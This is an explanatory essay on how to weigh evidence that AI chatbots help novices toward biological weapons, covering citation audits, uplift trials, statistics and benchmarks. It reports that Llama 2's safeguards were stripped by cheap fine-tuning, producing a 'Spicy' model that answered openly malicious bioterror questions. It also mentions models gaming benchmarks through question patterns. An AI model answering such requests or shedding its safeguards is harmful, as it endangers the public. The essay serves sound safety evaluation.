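Other authors used the paper despite these limits. 1a3orn found it cited in several policy documents. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, cited it in a passage that began with the flat prediction that AI "will increase the number of people who could commit acts of bioterrorism". Seger and colleagues cited it twice, once for the idea that models may reduce the expertise needed for dangerous research, and once in their first recommendation, as an example of why some models might be too dangerous to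 release.

### A hackathon in two versions

While 1a3orn was still writing, an overlapping team posted a larger experiment. In *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, to play terrorists who wanted to obtain a historical pandemic virus. For one to three hours, participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. One was Meta's chat version, and the other, nicknamed "Spicy", had lost its safeguards through further training. Participants could also search the web.

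Meta's version nearly always refused openly malicious requests, while the Spicy version nearly always tried to answer them. All but one participant found the Spicy version much more helpful. The researchers compared the chat logs with a private checklist of the information a person would need. No participant collected all of it, though one came very close.

This experiment compared two models, so it supports the claim that removing safeguards changes what a model will tell people. Gopal and colleagues put the cost of creating the Spicy version, which had its safeguards removed, at $200, compared with roughly $3 million to $6 million to rent the computing power for training the original. The experiment could not show whether participants got further with the Spicy version than they would have with the web alone. They may even have done worse, because the model invented facts and references,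 and participants wasted considerable time on them. The researchers had built their checklist from websites and scientific publications, so experts, at least, could find the information without a chatbot.

Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection. They replied that models act as tutors and that future models would be better tutors. They were not claiming that the model gave out unobtainable information. 1a3orn thought this made the experiment almost irrelevant to the conclusion. An argument about the abilities of future models needs reasons to expect those abilities, and watching people question Llama 2 for an afternoon provides few. The researchers' main reason was the past rate of improvement in AI. That has been a good guide to what models would know, but not yet to what novices would achieve in a laboratory.

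The paper changed within days of its release. Critics, including 1a3orn, had pointed out that the study had no search-engine group. They had also noticed that the researchers gave the Spicy version extra training on published virology papers, then attributed the dangerous information to the model rather than the papers. On 1 November 2023 the team posted a second version, with a title that now referred to "future" large language models. They had originally called withholding weights "the only way" to prevent people from abusing AI to cause mass harm, and now described it as necessary but not sufficient. They also added that the extra virology training had not appreciably improved the model.

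1a3orn objected to that last addition because the paper didn't compare the Spicy version with and without the virology training, so readers could not see the basis for the claim. 1a3orn also took it to imply that developers could leave virology out of a model's original training and then release the weights safely, since nobody could easily put the knowledge back. That inference goes too far, because Llama 2 may already have learned from similar papers, in which case training it on more would change little. A model never trained on any might gain much more.

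Authors often revise preprints (papers posted before peer review), and most of these revisions made the claims more accurate. But a reader who follows a citation should check which version the citing author had read. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) still cites the paper, under its later title.

### What the critics of the audit answered

A co-author of the hackathon paper replied under 1a3orn's post, speaking only for themselves. They agreed that a search-engine control would have made the experiment substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed one beforehand and decided against it. The co-author also agreed that the paper does not show that existing open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts.

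They kept their argument about future models. In their view, a chatbot is more like a cheap expert who can explain why an experiment failed than like a library. They wrote that when they started out in a laboratory, they mostly needed to ask a senior student which procedure to use, and that a chatbot could now answer many of those questions. They asked whether the sceptics would bet on language models having almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years. They argued that anyone who would not should explain why weapons research would be different.

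1a3orn answered that the questions in this example are innocent. Companies let their closed models answer such questions too, so keeping weights private would not remove the help. The original post also described a thought experiment in which nobody had search engines until 2020. Biosecurity researchers in that world could have warned, in almost the same words as Gopal and colleagues, that search engines make dangerous knowledge easier to use, and few people would have accepted that as a reason to outlaw them. The thought experiment shows that making dangerous knowledge easier to use cannot justify a ban by itself, though it doesn't show that the effect of chatbots is small. The two sides disagreed about the size of that effect, and in 2023 neither had a public measurement of it.

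Other commenters defended the policy paper. Seger and colleagues had stated in a footnote that they did not claim existing models were too risky and made no predictions about the next generation. None of their recommendations called for a ban on existing models. 1a3orn admitted that the audit should have paid more attention to the difference between present and future models, but pointed to an earlier page, where Seger and colleagues called it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to make extreme risks real. The two passages are compatible, since people can prepare for something without predicting it, but someone who read only the earlier page would be more alarmed than the footnote justifies.

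One of the policy paper's co-authors accepted that the audit had made valid criticisms of the biorisk literature the paper cited and of how strongly the paper had put its case. The same exchange exposed a mistake by 1a3orn, who had justified the choice of paper by writing that many AI policy people had praised it as good and thoughtful. The four people 1a3orn linked to were all co-authors of the paper, and according to the one who replied, none of them had praised it in those terms.

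### Which charges survive

The criticism of the experiments is correct, since neither could show that a chatbot helps more than the internet does, and a co-author of the later one agrees. The criticism of the policy paper's citations is mostly correct too. Seger and colleagues gave the biological danger a prominent place, but they cited much less published evidence for it than the number of references suggests.

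1a3orn's broadest accusation was that, apart from Anthropic's hidden data, nothing in the citation trail could have led to the conclusion that open models are fine. That is a little too strong, because both experiments could have failed. The chatbots could have given the students nonsense for an hour, and the Spicy version of Llama 2 could have been useless. Their success is therefore evidence for the first rung of the ladder, that models state dangerous information. But neither experiment could have shown that the models were no better than a search engine, which is the possibility policy makers most need someone to test.

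"Advocacy with weak biological evidence" describes the policy paper better than "propaganda" in its narrow sense. Seger and colleagues wrote openly that they were arguing for a position. They also set out the benefits of open models and wrote that existing ones arguably fell short of the critical threshold for the most extreme risks. Much of their case rests on points that the audit did not examine, such as the danger of cyberattacks and the fact that nobody can recall a model after its release. 1a3orn's allegation that one funder paid for much of the work in the citation trail does not change what the experiments could show. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to hold back a future model if an assessment found that its risks outweighed its benefits, and wanted governments to enforce safety measures where the stakes were high enough. The audit's opening summary, that the paper argues for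 banning powerful open models, oversimplifies this position.

The audit is also out of date, because it describes the evidence as of autumn 2023. A few months later RAND published its comparison of teams with and without chatbots, and by 2026 researchers had run controlled studies both on computers and in a laboratory. Sceptics can therefore no longer use the audit to show that nobody has run a proper experiment.

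### Counting one study ten times

Medicine has the same problem. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Steven Greenberg traced a claim about a protein's role in a muscle disease through 242 papers. He found that researchers tended not to cite studies that weakened the claim. Papers with no data of their own repeated the claim, which made it look better supported, and some authors cited a hypothesis as if it were an established fact.

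The citations that 1a3orn traced contain similar distortions. The classroom exercise gained authority each time an overview or a meeting statement cited it, although none of them added data. Some of the reading may also have been selective. A paper by a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, then part of the University of Oxford, argued that developing a usable weapon is a far greater obstacle than acquiring basic knowledge. 1a3orn could find no mention of the paper on two forums where people were debating the danger.

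The likelihood ratio shows how far this can mislead a reader. Suppose a reader thinks it 10% likely, or odds of 1 to 9, that chatbots substantially help novices towards a biological weapon, and then learns of a study with a likelihood ratio of 2.

counted once: 1/9 × 2 = 2/9, or about 18%

Now suppose that the reader sees ten reports, each citing that study, and takes them for ten separate pieces of evidence.

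counted ten times: 1/9 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024/9, or about 99%

The reader has gone from doubt to near certainty, and nobody has collected any new data along the way.

Even a study that provides almost no evidence can mislead readers who count it more than once. If its likelihood ratio is 1.1, counting it once raises a reader's probability estimate from 10% to about 11%, but counting it ten times raises the estimate to about 22%. Repeated counting has no effect only if the ratio is exactly 1.

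Related studies are harder to combine. Emily Soice and Kevin Esvelt worked on both the classroom exercise and the hackathon, and neither experiment had a group without a chatbot. If each had a ratio of 2, the reader should end up at about 31% if they were fully independent, but stay at 18% if the hackathon only repeated what the exercise had already shown. The right figure is in between, probably closer to 18%, because the missing control group weakens both experiments in the same way.

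Reassuring results can be counted more than once just as easily. Suppose a reader thinks the claim is 50% likely and gives RAND's finding of no benefit a likelihood ratio of 0.5. Counting the finding once lowers that belief to about 33%, while counting it ten times lowers it to about one in a thousand. RAND's report, its newsletter and the news coverage all describe the same twelve attack plans, so they are one piece of evidence.

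## Checking the experiments with people

Few experiments have compared people who had an AI model with people who did not, and much of the argument about uplift refers to the same handful. A reader can check one without training in statistics, but needs to read the methods section, because summaries and press releases leave out most of its important details.

### Nine questions for the methods section

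- Did a control group do the same task without the model? If not, nobody can tell how much of the result is due to the model.
- Did chance decide who got the model? When participants choose for themselves, the keenest people may all end up on one side. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly, and does so better in large groups.
- Did the researchers file their plan with a public registry before they saw any results? This is called *pre-registration*. People who measure 20 things will often find one that looks impressive by luck, and a registered plan shows which result they had meant to rely on.
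- What counted as success? A correct answer, a plan that judges like and a working product in a test tube belong on different rungs of the ladder of claims.
- How many people succeeded? Readers tend to look at how many took part, but when success is rare, even a large trial has little to compare.
- Did the graders know who had used the model? Graders who expect AI to help may mark its users up without meaning to.
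- Were the model's safeguards on? If so, a poor result may only show that the model refused to help.
- How good were the participants at using AI? An experiment of this kind measures the person and the model together.
- Which models did the participants use, and how old are those models now?

### The early trials

RAND's planning exercise, published in January 2024, had a control group but compared only twelve teams, too few to rule out a useful gain. OpenAI published a larger trial the same month. It randomly assigned 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students to work with either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score, on a ten-point scale, by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students.

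Neither gain was statistically significant, partly because OpenAI set a stricter threshold to account for testing several outcomes. This correction guards against false alarms. Someone who tests ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% level has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the model has no effect. But a stricter threshold also makes a real effect easier to miss. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, objected that OpenAI's correction was too severe. He had a point, because in a safety test a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. "Not significant" was an accurate description of the result, but readers learn more from the size of the gains and how uncertain they were.

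In 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons lab, ran a pilot study of uplift in a real biology laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, group it with other hands-on studies that had ten participants or fewer, were short, or both. Such pilots help researchers test a study design, but they measure uplift poorly. Suppose four of five people succeed with a model, and only one of five without it. Even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

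### A fourfold gain on the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a much larger effect. Researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, gave novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without chatbots had taken four of the eight sets of tasks, and the novices with chatbots beat them on three of them.

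An interval that far above 1 makes luck an unlikely explanation. But readers should look for the two rates behind any multiple, because even a small gain produces a large multiple when the starting rate is low. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post about the study, gives the accuracy as 5% without chatbots and 17% with them. On those figures, novices with chatbots still got about five answers in six wrong. Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3.4, so the published 4.16 probably comes from a statistical model.

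The experiments also had few participants. Ten people with no science background answered the written questions, sometimes with chatbots and sometimes without. Another 47, who could program, did the coding tasks, usually one each, either with chatbots or without. Having the ten people switch is sensible because it compares each person with themselves, but with so few people, one who is unusually good with chatbots can affect many of the answers. Most of these participants earned an hourly wage with no bonus for being right. The researchers point out that this left little reason to cheat, but it also left little reason to persist with a hard question when no chatbot was available, which could have exaggerated the gap.

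The safeguards did not hinder participants much, since 89.6% reported little trouble getting the information they wanted. But chatbots working alone often scored higher than the people using them, so participants sometimes failed to get or use correct answers that the models could produce.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In Active Site's trial, participants had to produce physical results. From June to August 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had no protocols or teachers, and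 had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones.

The trial does well on most of the nine questions. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before participants began. Participants handed in their samples under random codes, so the scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The chatbots ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, so refusals probably don't explain the result. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

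The researchers changed some details along the way. After the laboratory work ended, they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because the supplies they had handed out limited how much anyone could make. They made this change before they found out who had been in which group, which makes it less suspicious than if they had known which group it favoured.

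Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the organisation's own summary, gives the success rates for each task.

| Outcome | With chatbots | Internet only | Role in the registered plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% (4 of 77) | 7% (5 of 76) | Main outcome |
| Keeping cells alive | 69% | 55% | Secondary outcome |
| Joining pieces of DNA | 16% | 18% | Secondary outcome |
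| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | Secondary outcome |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | Secondary outcome |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | Warm-up |

The biggest difference was in keeping cells alive, which the chatbot group also did about six days sooner. The P value was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. This means that if chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (51 of 64 against 40 of 64) and the P value was 0.025. But the researchers tested four secondary outcomes without adjusting the threshold. If chatbots had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one P value below 0.05. Chatbots may well have helped people keep cells alive, but this trial alone isn't enough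 to establish that.

### What four against five can show

Researchers often compare two groups with a *risk ratio*, which is one group's success rate divided by the other's. Here it is 5.2% divided by 6.6%, or 0.79, so the chatbot group did slightly worse. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because if two more people in the chatbot group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a new interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. This interval is so wide that the data are compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, having no effect, or multiplying it by about 2.6.

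*Power* is the chance that a trial will produce a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group would finish the core tasks. Far fewer people finished in both groups. The researchers later estimated that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which here would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%, a little less than double.

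A reader can calculate the study's power to detect a full doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%. With groups of this size, the standard error (the typical amount by which luck shifts the measured gap) is about 4.8 percentage points. The researchers used a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the measured gap must be at least about 1.645 standard errors to count as statistically significant.

gap needed ≈ 1.645 × 4.8 ≈ 7.9 points

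gap expected from a doubling = 13.2 − 6.6 = 6.6 points

extra luck needed ≈ (7.9 − 6.6) / 4.8 ≈ 0.27 standard errors

Luck is at least that favourable about 39% of the time, so the power is about 39%. The real figure is lower, because the researchers switched to a stricter method, Fisher's exact test, before they knew the results. They did so because this approximation works badly when successes are rare. With five successes in the internet group, the chatbot group would have needed 13 for a significant result under the exact test, but a true doubling would produce only about ten on average. Allowing for luck in both groups, the exact test would detect a doubling about 29% of the time. On either calculation, the trial was more likely to miss a doubling than to find one.

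The trial is weak evidence against a modest benefit on the core tasks and strong evidence against a very large one. Nine people succeeded, four of them in the chatbot group. If chatbots doubled the success rate, each of the nine would have had about a two-in-three chance of being in that group, and the chance that exactly four were is about 10%. If chatbots had no effect, the chance is about 25%. The likelihood ratio for a doubling, compared with no effect, is about 0.42, so a reader who had thought the two equally likely should now put a doubling at about 30%. For a fivefold effect, the likelihood ratio is about 0.03.

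### The estimate of 1.4

Hong and colleagues also published a figure more favorable to the chatbots than the registered result. They used a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that chatbots would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%.

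This estimate is *post hoc*, meaning the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data. They had a good reason, since so few people had finished the core tasks that the planned test could reveal little. They also tried several versions of the model and got broadly similar answers. But a post-hoc analysis gives even honest researchers more freedom to arrive at an interesting result, so the estimate is better treated as a reason for another trial than as a second finding of equal weight.

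The 1.42 is also for a single typical task, whereas the registered ratio of 0.79 is for finishing all three core tasks. For finishing all three, the same model gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The 1.42 and the 0.79 are easy to mix up because their intervals happen to have the same upper end, 2.62.

In another analysis, the researchers compared how far people got. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the chatbot group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. Nobody could complete a later step without completing the earlier ones, so a small lead at the start of a task tends to persist through the later steps. The 21 steps are therefore much closer to four pieces of evidence than to 21, though they do suggest that chatbots got more people started.

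A sceptic who cites only 0.79 and an alarmed writer who cites only 1.4 are both quoting the paper correctly but incompletely. A fair summary would be that chatbots did not significantly increase completion of the core tasks, and that a later analysis of the same data suggested a modest benefit but did not rule out the possibility of none.

### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people while the trial was under way, before anyone had results. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 30 were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. The table gives the median forecast for the share of each trial group that would finish the core tasks.

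| | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Most forecasters overestimated both the novices' ability and how much chatbots would help them. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, mainly because they overestimated the novices. Their two medians imply that chatbots would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, the smallest multiple in the table and close to the later post-hoc estimate. Superforecasters expected low success rates but still thought chatbots would double them. With only 17 virologists, the difference between the groups could partly be luck, and Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from it.

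Forecasts collected in advance make it harder for anyone to claim afterwards that they knew the result all along. They also show that the researchers published a result that could embarrass their own field, since many of the people most familiar with the question had expected a large effect and the trial showed none. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which is a sensible change for a small trial of one part of the problem.

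### Checking other accounts against the paper

People will usually hear about a trial secondhand. Hindustan Times gets the main result right but calls the study the first randomised trial of uplift in a wet lab. Hong and colleagues claim only that it was the largest, and they cite earlier pilots. The article also reports that people who relied more on their chatbots did no better. The researchers tested this only for keeping cells alive, and their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit from heavy use.

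In the same article, Luca Righetti, a senior author, warns readers not to dismiss the fact that some novices managed to "synthesise a virus". The participants made only a harmless virus, using DNA that the researchers supplied. They did each task separately and did not have to connect the tasks into one process, obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

Even a research team's own summary can blur its paper's distinction between registered and post-hoc analyses. Active Site's summary reports the 5% and 7% success rates alongside a likely uplift range of 0.69 to 2.4, which comes from the post-hoc model. The interval for the registered comparison is much wider, at 0.24 to 2.62, so someone who read only the summary would think the trial was more precise than it was. The summary also says the chatbot group was ahead at 16 of 17 steps, while the paper says 21 of 22. The steps were probably counted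 differently, and the discrepancy matters little because there is only one exception in each count.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices* is an example of a headline based on a secondary outcome. The 69% is correct, but 55% of the internet group also succeeded. Omitting the second number makes the chatbots seem responsible for all of the novices' success, though the article mentions that the chatbots did not substantially improve overall results.

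### Why computers and laboratories gave different answers

The participants in the two 2026 studies had much the same chatbots, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The gap between the studies' results must therefore come mainly from the tasks and the people rather than the age of the models.

Someone answering a test question can paste a clear question, written by an expert, into a chatbot. In the laboratory, novices had to notice that something was wrong, describe it and judge whether the reply made sense. Hong and colleagues suggest that many of them lacked the background to do this. Their participants had four hours of training in using chatbots, and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any chatbot. Over the eight weeks, the chatbot group became less convinced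 that chatbots were helping, while the other group became more convinced that chatbots would have helped them.

The results only partly fit the usual explanation, which is tacit knowledge. Keeping cells alive depends heavily on careful handling and a practised eye, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, far more than the researchers had predicted. Joining DNA begins with a puzzle that people can solve entirely on a computer, but the chatbot group did no better there than the internet group.

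In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, published an analysis of what had gone wrong with that puzzle. Participants had to pick the right pieces from a set of 17 and choose a suitable way of joining them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the chatbot group who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 of them succeeded, so the other 44 seemed to have known what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

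Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had ordered several pieces at once, with the correct ones among them. They went through the laboratory notebooks and checked which pieces each person had used in their last attempt. The revised count is very different:

- 77 people were in the chatbot group
- 60 requested materials
- 33 used the right pieces
- 29 of those also used the right method
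- 12 succeeded

Among people who had the right plan, 12 out of 29 (about 41%) therefore succeeded, compared with 12 out of 56 (about 21%) in the original count. The chatbots had often recommended the wrong pieces or method. Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the chatbots would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

The people who worked out the right plan may have been more capable anyway, so the new count's 41% is probably too high for everyone else. Rodriguez and colleagues themselves present it as an upper figure. Their count also covers only the people with chatbots. It explains why so many of them failed, but not why the internet group, which had no chatbot to mislead it, succeeded at about the same rate. The most likely explanation is that chatbots saved their users time, but the chatbots' errors then cancelled some of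 that benefit. Consistent with this, Hong and colleagues found that the chatbot group made its first requests sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right materials.

Anyone who cites the fourfold gain as evidence about laboratory work, or the laboratory trial as evidence that chatbots can't help with planning, is using the wrong study.

### What the result says about the models of late 2026

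Active Site's participants worked mostly with models that were available in June 2025. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

The trial showed that about 7% of novices could finish the core tasks in eight weeks with a well-stocked laboratory and the internet, and newer chatbots don't change that figure. Writing for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, a senior author on the trial considers this baseline one of the trial's most useful results because experts had disagreed about it so widely.

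How much newer models would add is harder to judge. Models from 2026 avoid several of the old mistakes and, Rodriguez and colleagues report, cope better with badly worded questions. As a rough estimate, if all 60 people who requested materials had received perfect advice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have joined the DNA correctly rather than 12. That would be 32% of the chatbot group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is optimistic for the reasons already given, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, better advice alone could turn no difference between the groups into a sizeable one.

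Other evidence suggests that AI advice is not yet reliable. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the five agents tested in September 2026, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents were much better at interpreting earlier experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but had failed to use it. An expert could supply such a hint, but a novice probably could not. However, the test involved no people, and it comes from a start-up's own website. OpenAI's latest safety report has a similar gap. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much laboratory work the model could do on its own, but the laboratory was simulated.

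The forecasters expect slow progress. After they saw the 2025 result, their median prediction was that 7% of a chatbot group would finish the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that most forecasters have underestimated how fast models improve on benchmarks, so these figures could be too low, especially because the forecasters made them before anyone knew how many of the failures came from bad advice.

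Only another trial can replace these guesses with a measurement. Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. But trials will always lag behind the models. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and METR counted four new frontier models released while it ran. The METR post proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the faster tests that developers run on each new model. According to the post, this approach would suit only models whose release a developer can still restrict, which rules out open-weight ones.

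Until newer results are available, the 2025 trial can serve as a starting point. It is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn many novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It also makes a very large effect from late-2026 chatbots somewhat less likely than benchmark scores alone would suggest, but it provides little evidence about whether those chatbots could double a novice's chances. It provides almost no evidence about trained biologists, because the researchers excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

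## Checking test scores and AI developers' safety reports

Laboratory trials can't keep pace with new models, so before a release developers rely mostly on benchmarks and short exercises with experts. Developers publish the results in a system card. A reader who sees one of these results in a news story or policy paper needs to know what the test measured, who else took it, and what score would have changed the developer's conclusion.

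### Why low scores are stronger evidence than high ones

Anyone trying to grow a virus has to work out why experiments fail. A model that can't answer questions about failed experiments probably can't guide a beginner through the work, so a low score helps to rule out the danger. A high score shows only that the model has one necessary skill. Its user would still have to ask the right questions, carry out the advice by hand and get materials.

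Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model that can give novices substantial help has a 95% chance of beating the expert average on a test, and a model that can't has a 60% chance. Before seeing the result, a reader thinks the model is equally likely to be either kind.

model beats the experts: 0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6, so belief in the danger rises from 50% to about 61%

model falls short: 0.05 / 0.40 ≈ 0.13, so belief drops to about 11%

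The low score deserves that weight only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. Researchers call this *elicitation*, and it includes choosing how to word the questions, which tools the model can use and how many attempts it gets.

*Construct validity* is whether a test measures what people say it measures. A set of virology questions can be a valid test of virology knowledge but a poor test of whether a model would help a terrorist, so readers have to judge the test against the particular claim it is used to support. *Saturation* is when scores are so close to the top that a test no longer distinguishes between models. In the example, once harmless models also beat the experts 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the result, so the test no longer provides evidence about whether a model is harmful.

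### The Virology Capabilities Test

Writers on this subject cite SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test more than any other benchmark. In a review for the research institute Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined developers' tests and thought this one much more informative than its rivals. Virologists wrote and checked its troubleshooting questions. Many include an image, and SecureBio intended all of them to be impossible to look up. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from November 2026, the test excludes explicitly hazardous material, so it measures relevant knowledge and not the ability to carry out an attack.

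The experts who set the baseline averaged only 22.1%, even though they had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities. The score is low largely because a question earns credit only if the person chooses every correct option and no wrong ones. On a question with five statements to judge, someone who was right about each statement 74% of the time would get the whole question right 22% of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). Someone who was right 90% of the time would score 59%. A model that scores nearly three times as high as the experts may therefore be right about individual statements only moderately more often.

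Changing the answer format can also change the result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that OpenAI used an early version of the test with one correct answer per question. Its o1 and o3 models both scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology than o1. When SecureBio tested the two models in the harder format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

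OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The first version SecureBio tested, which had no biological filters, scored about 61%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It is fairer to compare that score with o3's 44% than with the 59% in o3's system card, which would make it look as if models had barely improved in a year and a half.

Small differences between scores mean little. For a score of 61% on about 300 questions, the standard error is:

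√(0.61 × 0.39 / 300) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

The 95% range is therefore about five or six points either way, if the questions are a fair sample of those SecureBio could have written. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points more than GPT-6 Astra. Both models answered the same questions, so the comparison between them is somewhat more precise than this range suggests, but three points is still a small difference. Beam took only the 107 questions without images, which widens the range for a similar score to about nine points either way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the full test as 279 questions, while earlier accounts give 322. SecureBio has probably revised the set, which is another reason to be careful when comparing scores from different years.

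Models sometimes do well on tests by spotting patterns in how people write the questions. SecureBio has made a second version of the test that is harder to game this way, and GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on that version, so shortcuts probably don't explain its result. The score's implications for attacks are much less certain. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who lead SecureBio and its AI team, call the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk "an open question".

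### Epoch's review and SecureBio's defence

Ho and Berg examined what eight developers had published by June 2025 and found no information on biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. By February 2026, Mueller and Donoughe listed xAI among the developers that had cited SecureBio's tests. A model card with no biological results is not evidence that the model is safe, because the developer may not have tested for biological risks.

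Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Many of them were poor measures of bioterrorism risk. In one, models had to find errors deliberately added to published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Another resembled a science quiz. Models were scoring near the maximum on both, but not on the Virology Capabilities Test.

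Developers described most of their other tests too briefly for outsiders to judge. In one trial, Anthropic measured how much its model improved people's plans for acquiring a weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant extra risk at five times that score, or 125%. This makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and the card did not give the range. Some secrecy about such trials is justified, but knowing the top score seems unlikely to help an attacker.

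Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. The tests also left out manual skill and access to a laboratory, which sceptics consider the main obstacles. But the results made the danger plausible enough that Ho and Berg could not rule it out.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* is a defence of benchmarks against people who dismiss them for missing the real obstacles. It ranks evidence in four tiers, from weakest to strongest:

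1. theoretical arguments
2. tests of models on a computer
3. uplift studies in real laboratories
4. actual attacks or near misses

SecureBio compares benchmarks to the test-tube studies that come before a clinical trial. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a good uplift study costs millions, and testers can rerun the benchmark on every new model. The ranking assumes that each study is done well. SecureBio considers a study done over a weekend with ten friends in a rented laboratory hardly better than an anecdote, although it would technically belong to the third tier.

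The defence works for comparing models over time. It works less well for ruling out danger, which SecureBio also lists as a strength of benchmarks, because the leading models no longer get low scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored far above the typical expert on all of SecureBio's knowledge tests. SecureBio suggests recording where people go wrong in a laboratory trial and checking whether benchmark questions pick up the same mistakes. If they did, a cheap test could replace some expensive trials. Without that link, nobody can tell how much a ten-point gain on a benchmark would change laboratory success.

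### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 could do this. Ho and Berg quote the company as calling the step "precautionary and provisional" and saying that "clearly ruling out" the danger was no longer possible.

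An earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, had scored below even Anthropic's most cautious thresholds, so the company could rule out the danger. Opus 4 scored too high for that, but none of the tests could confirm that it was dangerous, so Anthropic had to decide what to do without knowing. It added protections because clearing a dangerous model could do far more harm than restricting a harmless one. A developer who saw only a 5% chance of danger might sensibly do the same, even though the protections would probably turn out to be unnecessary.

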